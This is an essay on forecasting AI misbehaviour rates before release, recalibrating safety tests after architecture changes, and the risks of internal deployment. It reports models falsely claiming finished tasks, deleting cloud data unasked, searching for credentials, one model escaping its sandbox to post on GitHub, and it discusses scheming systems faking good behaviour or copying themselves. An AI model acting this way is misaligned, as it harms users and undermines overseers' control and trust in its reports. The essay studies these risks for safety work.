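| Behaviour | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
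|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Hate | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Sexual content | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.4 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Simulation underestimated harassment by nearly the same factor for three releases in a row, and multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast by the factor from GPT-5.2 would have cut the error from 1.7 to 1.1. Correcting the forecasts for the other eight kinds of content in the same way would have made all of them worse. For violent wrongdoing, it would have changed an exact forecast of 15.9 to 64. Averaging the factors from both earlier releases does better, but still improves only about half of the forecasts.

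Some of this scatter is chance, because the rarer behaviours were seen in only a few cases, and some may come from the replay software. Even so, the errors were more consistent in size than in direction. Of the 27 forecasts for disallowed content, 21 were within a factor of 2 and all were within a factor of about 4. A developer could have used the factor of 4 as a safety margin, and widened a release only if four times the forecast was still below the limit. This margin would not have covered calculator hacking, which depends on a tool.

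### Replaying work that uses tools

An AI agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running commands and contacting other services. The results depend on systems outside the conversation, which will have changed by the time anyone replays it. Developers also can't safely let an unreleased model act on the live systems, because it could leak or destroy the data the test is meant to protect.

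Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model make up the tools' responses. They worked with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, and gave this tool simulator four aids:

- the record of the original task, so that it can return the same result for the same call and reproduce failures such as a lost connection
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a sealed environment where it can run commands
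- a searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other tasks
- read-only access to network services

To test how realistic the simulation was, a judge based on GPT-5.4 compared two endings of the same task, one real and one simulated, and chose the one it thought was real. Without the four aids, it chose the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from a judge that could not tell the endings apart.

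The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so another judge might notice things that this one missed. An ending can also look realistic even if misbehaviour occurs at the wrong rate. OpenAI reports that replaying GPT-5.4 on its own tasks produced rates of misaligned behaviour that were "just about" within the margin of error of the real ones. The experiment included only tasks for which OpenAI had the complete code. The record of the original task is also less useful when the new model approaches the work differently, which is when a forecast would be most valuable.

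The replayed model in that test was GPT-5.5. For its successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the judge chose the simulated ending less often, 42 and 42.6 percent of the time. OpenAI used a newer model as the judge for both, so the lower rates may not mean that the simulation got worse.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Only the developer has the private conversations that this method needs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates in real use.

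The WildChat conversations were two to three years old, and about two-thirds of them contained no more than two user messages. The forecasts were still informative, with 95 percent falling within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although the model did not exist when people wrote those messages. In a direct comparison on three models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 64 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing.

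Outside testers usually can't see a model's reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A confident answer alone gives a grader little evidence that the model was uncertain.

WildChat did much worse on the six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, with errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. That figure probably reflects a few very large misses, since the same six make up most of the eight misaligned behaviours whose average error was 3.6. Even so, old chats are a poor basis for forecasting how agents behave, because they contain little of the work people now give to agents.

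Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking by Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the two tests put them in almost the same order. This agreement doesn't show that either test predicts real use outside OpenAI, because Sheahan and Carroll had no rates from real use for the other companies' models. Williams and colleagues encourage other laboratories to check this on their own data.

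### Forecasts published at release

Williams and colleagues argued in a forum discussion of the study that "safety evals should be forecasts with post-release scorecards". OpenAI now publishes such forecasts in its models' system cards, but the scorecards have been harder to produce.

In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that 56 in every 100,000 of the model's replies would break the company's harassment policy, and described the forecasting method as still experimental. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the simulation had changed too much since then for a fair comparison between the April forecasts and GPT-5.5's real behaviour. The July card predicts only 8.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it found no significant difference in harassment between Sol and GPT-5.5. Most of the drop from 56 must therefore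 come from changes in the measurement or the conversations rather than the models. To score its forecasts, a developer has to keep a working copy of the old method until the results are in.

The July card forecasts 40 percent more disallowed sexual content than with GPT-5.5, and about 30 percent fewer false claims to have completed a task. It counts a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10 percent of the time, and does not adjust for the number of behaviours tested, so a few of the predicted changes may be noise. To check the simulation, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and found a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure only the error from the replay environment, and changes in what users ask can add to the error in a real forecast.

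One of the July forecasts has a reported outcome. In simulations of coding work inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored Sol's real internal use. The match is encouraging because agents' behaviour is the hardest to simulate. But it is not a clean test, since some of the tasks replayed in the simulations came from staff who were already using an early version of Sol.

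OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and reported about half as many serious flags for GPT-6 Astra as for Sol (34 against 73). With so few flags, the true reduction could be from about 30 to 70 percent. However, Astra drew more flags than Sol for searching for login credentials. The card's section on these simulations compares the two models only with each other, and does not check the July forecasts for Sol against what Sol did after release.

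## How much of an old calibration carries over to a new architecture?

Williams and colleagues tested their forecasts only on closely related models. They warn against reading the results as evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden jumps in what a model can do in its setting. A new architecture could make the forecasts inaccurate by behaving differently on familiar requests, or by attracting requests nobody made before.

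### Abilities that old conversations never use

Replayed conversations contain requests that people made to an older model, and people stop asking for things they learn a model can't do. If a new system can work unsupervised for a week or remember every earlier project, few old conversations will call for those abilities. A replay that stops after one reply wouldn't test them anyway.

Suppose a new system misbehaves in 2 of every 100,000 familiar tasks, as replay predicted. After release, 5 percent of its work consists of week-long projects that nobody gave the old model, and it misbehaves in 200 of every 100,000 of those. The overall rate is then 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 200, or 11.9 per 100,000. That is about six times the forecast, even with perfect replay software and a perfect grader. A correction factor from earlier releases wouldn't help, because those releases had no such projects. If the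 projects later grow to 20 percent of use, the rate rises to about 42 per 100,000, so even a factor measured in the first month would soon be out of date.

Old conversations can still reveal a new misbehaviour if the request that triggers it is familiar. For example, calculator hacking appeared when GPT-5.1 answered replayed messages from earlier ChatGPT conversations, probably because people were already asking for arithmetic. For rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations likely to cause trouble, but they say this would not be enough for dangers that arise from new affordances and don't show up in old conversations. No sampling method can recover a kind of conversation that is missing from the record. The developer can write new tasks to fill the gap, but then has to guess how people will use the system, which replay was meant to avoid.

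### Image classifiers that fell on one line

For familiar requests, the old calibration might carry over if the link between test results and behavior in use depends mainly on something other than architecture. Researchers have studied a similar question about accuracy, which is how well a model that does well on one set of data will do on data from elsewhere.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and tested each one on new images from its training source and on images from a different source. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour methods, which label a picture by finding similar ones, to large neural networks of several designs. Accuracy was usually lower on the unfamiliar images, but by a predictable amount. Plotted against each other on a scale that stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent,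 the two accuracies fell almost exactly on a straight line. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and a later imitation of it, the line explained 99.7 percent of the variation across 1,060 models. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4 percent across 162 models.

If safety tests worked like this, a developer could fit the line on old architectures and use it to forecast a new one's results, but some changes of data produced no line. Among models that were 95 percent accurate at spotting tumours in tissue from familiar hospitals, accuracy on tissue from a new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, no better than chance, to 95 percent. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures weakened the relation, and the line explained only 44 percent of the variation, compared with 93 percent when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures. *Accuracy on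 the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with better scores on familiar data do worse elsewhere.

CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, departed from the earlier trend. It learned from 400 million pictures paired with text from the web, and could sort pictures into the categories of ImageNet, the standard benchmark, without training on ImageNet's own examples. Earlier models lost much of their accuracy on seven collections of pictures from other sources. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), CLIP reduced this loss by up to 75 percent, so a prediction of its accuracy on those collections based on the earlier trend would have been too low. Fitting a classifier to CLIP's internal features using ImageNet's training pictures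 raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 percentage points, but its average accuracy on the other collections fell slightly, and nearly all of its advantage over the earlier trend disappeared.

CLIP differed from its predecessors in several ways. To find out which difference made it more robust, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures for *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). They trained some models on the pictures with captions and others on the same pictures with category labels. The captions made the models no more robust. Almost all of CLIP's gain in robustness came from its more varied training data, and CLIP's developers had already found that architecture and size did not affect the gain. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that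 CLIP was more robust than comparable standard models to natural differences between image sources, but generally not to other changes.

### Transformers and state-space models

Language models allow a more direct comparison of architectures. Each time a transformer produces a word, it can look back at all the earlier text. A state-space model such as Mamba instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, which makes long texts cheaper to process. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared Mamba with Llama, a transformer, using more than 6,000 saved copies of models from various points in training. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on general text and on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The two losses followed a curve:

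*L*(test) ≈ *K* × (*L*(general) − *E*₁)^κ + *E*₂

Here *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the lowest losses that the model could reach on each kind of text, and *K* and κ set the shape of the curve. The researchers changed one ingredient at a time and checked whether the curve moved. Changing the training text moved it a lot. Changing the architecture, with the training text and the method of splitting it into tokens held fixed, barely moved it. The table shows average losses for models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training:

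| Training text | Model | General text | Benchmark answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

Switching the training data from FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) to C4 (general web pages) barely changed Mamba's loss on general text but raised its loss on benchmark answers by 0.87. Switching architecture changed the benchmark loss by at most 0.16. A developer who trains a new architecture on the same data therefore has some reason to expect the old relation between the two losses to hold, at least for average performance.

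Some differences are larger than the averages show. The Mamba and Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu both had a loss of 2.90 on other FineWeb-Edu text, but on The Pile, which includes code and scientific papers, Mamba's loss was 4.02 and Llama's was 3.89. Mamba also had a higher loss on The Pile in the three other matched pairs trained only on web pages.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Sequence Modeling Architecture Influence Base Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models?*, found a much stronger effect of this kind. They first trained and tested 11 small models of different designs on the same mixture of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. Models with equal training loss had nearly equal test loss, whatever their design. They then trained models only on web pages and tested them on scientific papers and code. At equal training loss, test loss now varied widely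 by design, with ordinary transformers doing best and Mamba and similar models doing markedly worse. A standard set of benchmarks showed no significant gap between the larger models in the study, so the usual tests would not have revealed the difference.

Only some design changes had this effect. Removing some of Mamba's components, or changing how a transformer records the order of words, mostly affected how fast the models learned. Performance on unfamiliar text suffered when a model lost the ability to pick out any earlier piece of text directly. A developer may therefore be able to keep an old calibration after some architectural changes but not others, and for now has to find out which by experiment.

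Architectures can also differ in how they handle long texts. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) examined models that combine layers that look back over the whole text with layers that need less computation. Their ordinary loss curves almost coincided with a standard transformer's, but a measure of how well they used long contexts showed large gaps early in training that later shrank. Bae, Acun and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, found that hybrids of transformer and Mamba layers retrieved information from long texts better than either pure design. An agent that works for days depends heavily on long contexts, so tests on short conversations could suggest that an old calibration still holds when it has already failed for agents.

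A model's performance on one unfamiliar dataset may not predict its performance on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven datasets from other sources. They removed the part of each score that performance on familiar data could explain, and checked whether the remainders rose and fell together during training. The remainders for the same two datasets could be positively correlated in some models and negatively correlated in others.

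### From accuracy to misbehaviour

Accuracy and loss are averages over many questions, whereas misbehaviour is usually rare. An accuracy forecast that is off by 0.1 percentage points is excellent. For misbehaviour that occurs in 2 of every 100,000 conversations, the same error is 100 cases per 100,000, or 50 times the true rate. Two architectures could therefore lie on the same accuracy line and still differ greatly in how often they do something harmful.

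The language-model experiments by Mayilvahanan and Lu and their colleagues also stopped at an early stage, when the models had learned only to predict text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether similar losses mean similar behaviour. Later training largely determines whether a model refuses a dangerous request or lies about having finished a task. It can also change the relation between two tests even when the underlying model stays the same, as when CLIP lost its advantage after a small amount of further fitting.

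Deliberate misuse is another problem. Miller and colleagues explain their straight lines with a simple mathematical model in which the new data differ from the old in a random direction, unrelated to the classifiers under test. The line can disappear if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction. People who want harmful help from a language model choose their requests this way, because they keep whatever works on the system they are using.

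The little evidence that directly concerns safety points to the same danger. *The Devil behind the mask* (2025) studied diffusion language models, which fill in many words at once instead of writing them in order. These models resisted existing attacks about as well as ordinary ones did, but were highly vulnerable to an attack designed for their way of producing text. *CLASP* (2026) reports that hybrids of transformers and state-space models match or beat pure transformers on standard benchmarks but have weaknesses that pure transformers lack. In both cases the old tests were reassuring because their designers had learned from the failures of a different architecture.

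An old correction factor is still a better starting guess than none for common misbehaviours in ordinary chat, if the new system had similar training data and safety training. The developer should give the factor a wide uncertainty range until data from real use narrows it. The case for reusing the factor is much weaker for misuse and long agentic tasks.

### How engineers reuse evidence after a change

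Engineers have long had to decide what to do with safety evidence after changing a system. Developers of some safety-critical systems write a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014) propose labelling each piece of evidence with the versions of everything it depends on. For example, if engineers merged two parts of the software that estimates a truck's fuel level, the labels would show that an earlier analysis referred to the old design and needed repeating.

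With a new AI architecture, the labels would mark almost every test result as out of date, though results for a separate filter that screens users' requests might still be current. The labels wouldn't show how much evidence an outdated result still provides, but conservative Bayesian inference can estimate that. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) explains that assessors state only the prior beliefs they can defend. They then consider every full set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs and the evidence, and report the least favourable conclusion. That conclusion is cautious only about the claim being assessed, since a different claim would have a different worst case.

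Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method to a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. Let *w* be its probability of failure per driving scenario in winter, and *s* the probability in summer. In their example, the assessor holds three beliefs:

- Pr(*w* ≤ 0.0001) = 0.8
- Pr(*s* ≤ 0.0001) = 0.8
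- Pr(*s* ≤ *w*) = 0.9, the belief that summer is no worse than winter

Suppose the car then completes *n* winter scenarios and *m* summer scenarios without a failure. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of each possible pair (*w*, *s*) by (1 − *w*)ⁿ × (1 − *s*)ᵐ, so pairs with high failure probabilities lose weight. The assessor wants to know how confident to be that *s* is at most 0.001. With 200 safe summer scenarios and no winter record, the paper gives a confidence of 0.844. Adding 1,000 safe winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899. By the paper's estimate, 1,000 winter scenarios raise confidence about as much as 120 summer ones.

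The three beliefs allow a less favourable case than these figures suggest. The following set of probabilities satisfies all of them:

| Prior probability | Failure probability in winter (*w*) | Failure probability in summer (*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | just over 0.001 | just over 0.001 |
| 10% | 0 | just over 0.001 |

With these probabilities, confidence is 0.827 after the 200 summer scenarios and 0.847 once the 1,000 winter scenarios are included, so the winter record adds about 2 percentage points instead of 5.5. Nobody would hold exactly these beliefs (the second row has a car that always fails in winter), but the method has to allow for them because the assessor hasn't ruled them out.

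About three-quarters of the remaining doubt comes from the last row, where the car is perfect in winter and dangerous in summer. Safe winter driving can't reduce that doubt, because such a car would also drive safely in winter. If the assessor were only 80 percent confident that summer is no worse, all the prior doubt about summer could belong to that row, and the winter record would not raise the guaranteed confidence at all. Old evidence helps in this model only if the assessor is more confident that the change did no harm than that the car is safe in its new setting.

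That condition is hard to meet after a change of architecture. In the driving example, the car stays the same, and the assessor can support the "no worse" belief with weather and traffic records, which show that 14 percent of scenarios are adverse in winter and 9 percent in summer. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work. Earlier papers in the same tradition consider replacing software with other software that engineers think is better, but the engineers still need grounds for thinking so. An AI developer would probably cite the new system's good results on safety tests, but those results can't justify the belief while it is unclear whether the tests still predict behaviour. The belief also has to hold for each kind of failure separately, since a system that misbehaves less overall may still do something dangerous that its predecessor never did.

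### When a good measure misleads

In a well-known medical case, doctors were confident that a treatment did no harm because it improved the measure they were watching. People who have many premature heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress these beats, expecting the drugs to save lives. Doctors used the premature beats as a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the outcome of interest, in this case survival.

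The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that expectation. It enrolled people in whom the drugs had already suppressed premature beats, the surrogate, during a preliminary phase, then randomly assigned 1,498 of them to a drug (encainide or flecainide) or a placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug (8.3 percent) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent).

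Premature beats predicted death among patients who took no drug, but that didn't show that suppressing them would prevent it. A surrogate with a better record can also fail when the type of drug changes. Lowering blood pressure with diuretics reduces strokes and heart failure. In ALLHAT, a large American trial, doxazosin lowered blood pressure by a different mechanism and almost as much as a diuretic did, but patients taking it were about twice as likely to develop heart failure. A safety test that predicted the behaviour of transformers could mislead in the same way if a new architecture achieved good scores by a different mechanism.

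CAST could expose the error because it counted deaths and had a placebo group. A developer can borrow this design by keeping the old system in service during a limited release and randomly assigning users to the old or new system, so that both groups use the product in the same weeks. The old correction carries over for a given misbehaviour if the tests underestimate it by the same factor for both systems, say 3, but not if the factor is 3 for the old system and 9 for the new one. The comparison is cleanest in the first days, before people with the new system discover what else it can do and start giving it different work.

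## How long does recalibration take, and who is exposed meanwhile?

Developers can recalibrate a test for common misbehaviour within weeks. When Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with real use, they had all the traffic they needed within 21 days of release. Rarer failures take far more conversations to measure, and agents that spend a week on each task produce evidence much more slowly than chatbots.

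### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each conversation, independently of the others. The chance that *n* conversations contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with such a clean record, look for the value of *p* at which the record would stay clean only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost the same as −*p*, so

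*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have never had a disastrous complication with a particular operation. After 300 operations without one, a surgeon can rule out only a risk above 1 percent. The limit of 1 in 174 for the 520 requests in AdvBench comes from the same calculation.

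Turned around, the rule shows how long a clean record has to be. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean conversations, and the size of the release determines how long that takes:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean conversations | At 10,000 a day | At 100,000 a day | At 1 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days | 7 hours | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
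| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 300 days | 30 days | 3 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 8 years | 300 days | 30 days |

The last row matters for a popular product because a failure in 1 of every 10 million conversations would happen ten times a day in a service with 100 million conversations a day. For some catastrophes even that rate would be far too high, and no feasible trial could show that the rate was low enough.

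These times are minimums because they assume that no failure occurs and that the grader would catch one if it did. A system whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22 percent chance of completing the required conversations without a failure. With one failure, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 at 10,000 conversations a day takes 47 days instead of 30. If the grader catches only 70 percent of failures, the failure-free run has to be about 1.4 times as long. Even with enough conversations, 43 minutes is too short a test because people ask for different things at night and at weekends.

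Recalibration often requires measuring a failure's rate, which takes more data than ruling out a high one. To learn that a test underestimates the rate by a factor of 3, the developer has to see the failure happen. Measuring the rate to within roughly 25 percent takes about 60 cases, and therefore 20 times as many conversations as the rule of three requires for the same rate. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the developer would need 6 million conversations, which would take six days at a million a day but about 20 months at 10,000 a day.

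Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the upper limit on the failure rate in later calculations, in an effort to be conservative, may backfire. Suppose an old system fails in 2 of every 100,000 conversations, and a new one has completed 100,000 without a failure. The upper limit for the new system is 3 per 100,000, so a developer who treats the limit as the actual rate will keep the old system. But a system as bad as the old one would complete 100,000 conversations without a failure only about one time in seven, so the evidence favours the new one. Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the record with everything else the assessor knows, though for a new architecture that may be little.

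### Tasks that last a week

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents at a time, each on a week-long task. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 tasks then takes 3 weeks. Ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes 30 weeks, and ruling out 1 in 100,000 takes 300 weeks, or almost six years.

Counting the agents' individual actions instead of tasks gives more observations but saves no time. If each task consists of 1,000 actions, a failure in 1 of every 100,000 tasks is a failure in 1 of every 100 million actions. Ruling out that failure rate takes 300 million actions without a failure, which is the same 300,000 tasks.

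The company could finish in three weeks by running 100,000 agents at once, but all of them would work for a week before the company had a completed task to judge them by.

### Faster counts expose more people

A larger release shows sooner whether a system has a problem, but if it does, more people will be affected. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 conversations, and a week passes between the first failure and the decision to withdraw it. With 10,000 conversations a day, about 7 more failures will occur in that week. With a million a day, there will be about 700.

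For short conversations, a developer can avoid most of this delay by starting small and growing quickly. Three days at 10,000 conversations a day are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Three days at 100,000 a day then rule out 1 in 100,000, and three days at a million a day rule out 1 in a million. This takes nine days, compared with 300 at the starting size. If the true rate is just below the limit from one stage, the next stage could contain about 30 failures, but a developer who reviews cases promptly would hold the release after the first few. Even if each review takes a week, the schedule takes only a month.

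Agents can't follow this schedule, because no stage can be shorter than one task. If a task takes a week, each tenfold increase puts ten times as many agents to work for at least another week. Longer tasks also raise the stakes, since an agent can do more damage in a week than a chatbot can in one reply.

### How long developers wait now

Outside evaluators usually get days or weeks with a model before its release. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, used an AI model to collect the published figures, mostly from system cards and from reports by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and then spot-checked them. They include:

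| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | access 4 weeks before release, 3 weeks of evaluation |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
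| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many companies don't disclose these periods, so those in the table may not be typical. Evaluators also often test an earlier version than the one the public gets. Time was clearly short in at least one case. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

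The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI says at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluation, says the same period is often necessary for "substantially novel systems", which would presumably include a new architecture. Neither period includes recalibration, which starts once people use the system.

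A monitored release of the same length, four weeks, would be enough for some purposes. At 10,000 conversations a day, four weeks without a failure would rule out failure rates above about 1 in 93,000 conversations. If the system instead ran 1,000 week-long tasks at a time, the same result would rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,300 tasks.

Outside evaluators may soon have more time to study a model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic, the company he runs, has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee. They could follow a model through months of internal use instead of testing one version for a week.

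Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview spent much longer in restricted use than most models do. Staff got an early version on February 24, 2026, after a new 24-hour alignment review. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, describes about 12 parallel lines of assessment, none of which found evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after the review, in monitored internal use, and that Anthropic acknowledged that long-running work on a network is hard to test in a short period.

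Project Glasswing, the limited release to outside partners, began on April 7, six weeks after internal use started. Anthropic published an *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model the same day. The public still had no access four months after staff first got it. Early internal use revealed problems that the tests had missed, but staff were already working with the model before anyone knew about those problems.

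### Will the next model arrive first?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 just 73 days after Opus 4.5. In that time, a service with a million conversations a day could rule out failure rates above about 1 in 24 million, and one with 10,000 a day could rule out rates above about 1 in 240,000. A company running 1,000 week-long tasks at a time could rule out only rates above about 1 in 3,500 before its customers began moving to the next model.

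A developer can usually finish recalibrating the tests for all but the rarest failures while the model is still current if the model is used for chat, but often can't if it is used for long agentic tasks. The developer could combine the records of successive models, but not across a change of architecture, because the change removes much of the reason to think the next model is no worse. If later models keep the new architecture, the developer can start building a record across versions.

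The measurement also has to reach the people making the decision. A developer that needs three weeks of traffic and another month to check its graders will have its correction about 50 days after release. On a 73-day cycle, it then has little more than three weeks to apply the correction to the next model, which may already have finished training.

### Starting inside the company

Internal deployment, usually the first live stage, seems cautious because few people use the model and the company can withdraw it immediately.

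But people outside the company can be harmed even before a model is released. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, warns that thieves could steal the model's weights, or an employee could secretly misuse a powerful model. An agent pursuing unintended goals could also sabotage research or copy itself to computers outside the company's control. The public would bear these risks without knowing the model existed. METR therefore recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, along with stronger security and internal monitoring.

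In the Apollo Research report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) worry most about an AI company using a scheming system in its own research. Such a system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, and could gain access to more resources and influence the next models while its developers believed it was helping them. The report recommends testing for scheming before internal use, basing each person's level of access on what they need, and having a board oversee internal deployment.

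Restricting who can use a model doesn't necessarily confine its effects to the company. The OpenAI model that got out of its sandbox and posted to GitHub was in limited internal use at the time.

With a new architecture, good results on tests run before internal use can't justify broad access on their own, because nobody can tell how reliable those tests are until people use the system. Limits on access are more dependable, because a model that can't reach the company's weights or security systems is less dangerous whether or not the tests were right.

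Internal use also provides little evidence relative to its risks. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra. Even if these had produced no failures, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 1 in 18,000. Unmonitored use provides almost no evidence. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* raises the concern, based on public materials, that companies have largely left internal use unmonitored, even for work such as writing security-critical code. Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported findings from monitored internal use, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of the companies' internal use those findings cover.

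### The gap between internal and public models

If internal use is risky, holding back only the public release may protect people less than it appears to. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a July 2026 AI Futures Notes post by a member of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues that such a delay could make matters worse. The author mainly worries about a future model that automates AI research. If that model is misaligned, it could pass on its goals to a more capable successor. By the time the company tests the successor for public release, it may be able to fake good behaviour or outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it, so the company would need to intervene before the first model starts doing the research.

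With a long delay, the public and outside researchers also learn about new capabilities late, while a few people inside the company use them. The author tentatively advises against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. While the company holds the model back, it also gets no evidence from ordinary users to use in recalibration.

AI Futures Notes concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It says the biggest downside of public release is plausibly that it speeds up AI research elsewhere, because competitors can use the new model for research or to train their own models on its outputs. *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard* is more favourable to releasing a model to selected partners first, and argues that Project Glasswing gave advance warning of a sharp rise in cybersecurity capabilities. AI Futures Notes replies that such limited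 releases miss most of the benefits of a public one, including broad awareness of what AI can do.

Releasing the model to a small random sample of the public would be enough to calibrate the tests for common failures, and it would leave much less opportunity for misuse. But it would do little to close the gap that AI Futures Notes warns about.

Brinton proposes in *If it's not safe for the public* to close the gap by allowing companies to use only publicly released models for internal research. Companies would then have some evidence from ordinary use before a model helped build its successor. But the public would be the first to encounter any flaw the tests had missed, and a company eager to start its research would have a new reason to rush the release.

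### A fixed wait before internal use

Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a minimum wait of 10 days, possibly rising to 90, before a company can use a new model internally for anything except safety testing. The wait starts when the company sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies one set of weights, so that the company can't test one version and deploy another. The company may keep training the model during the wait. In an emergency, the auditor can allow early use of one named version for a specific incident.

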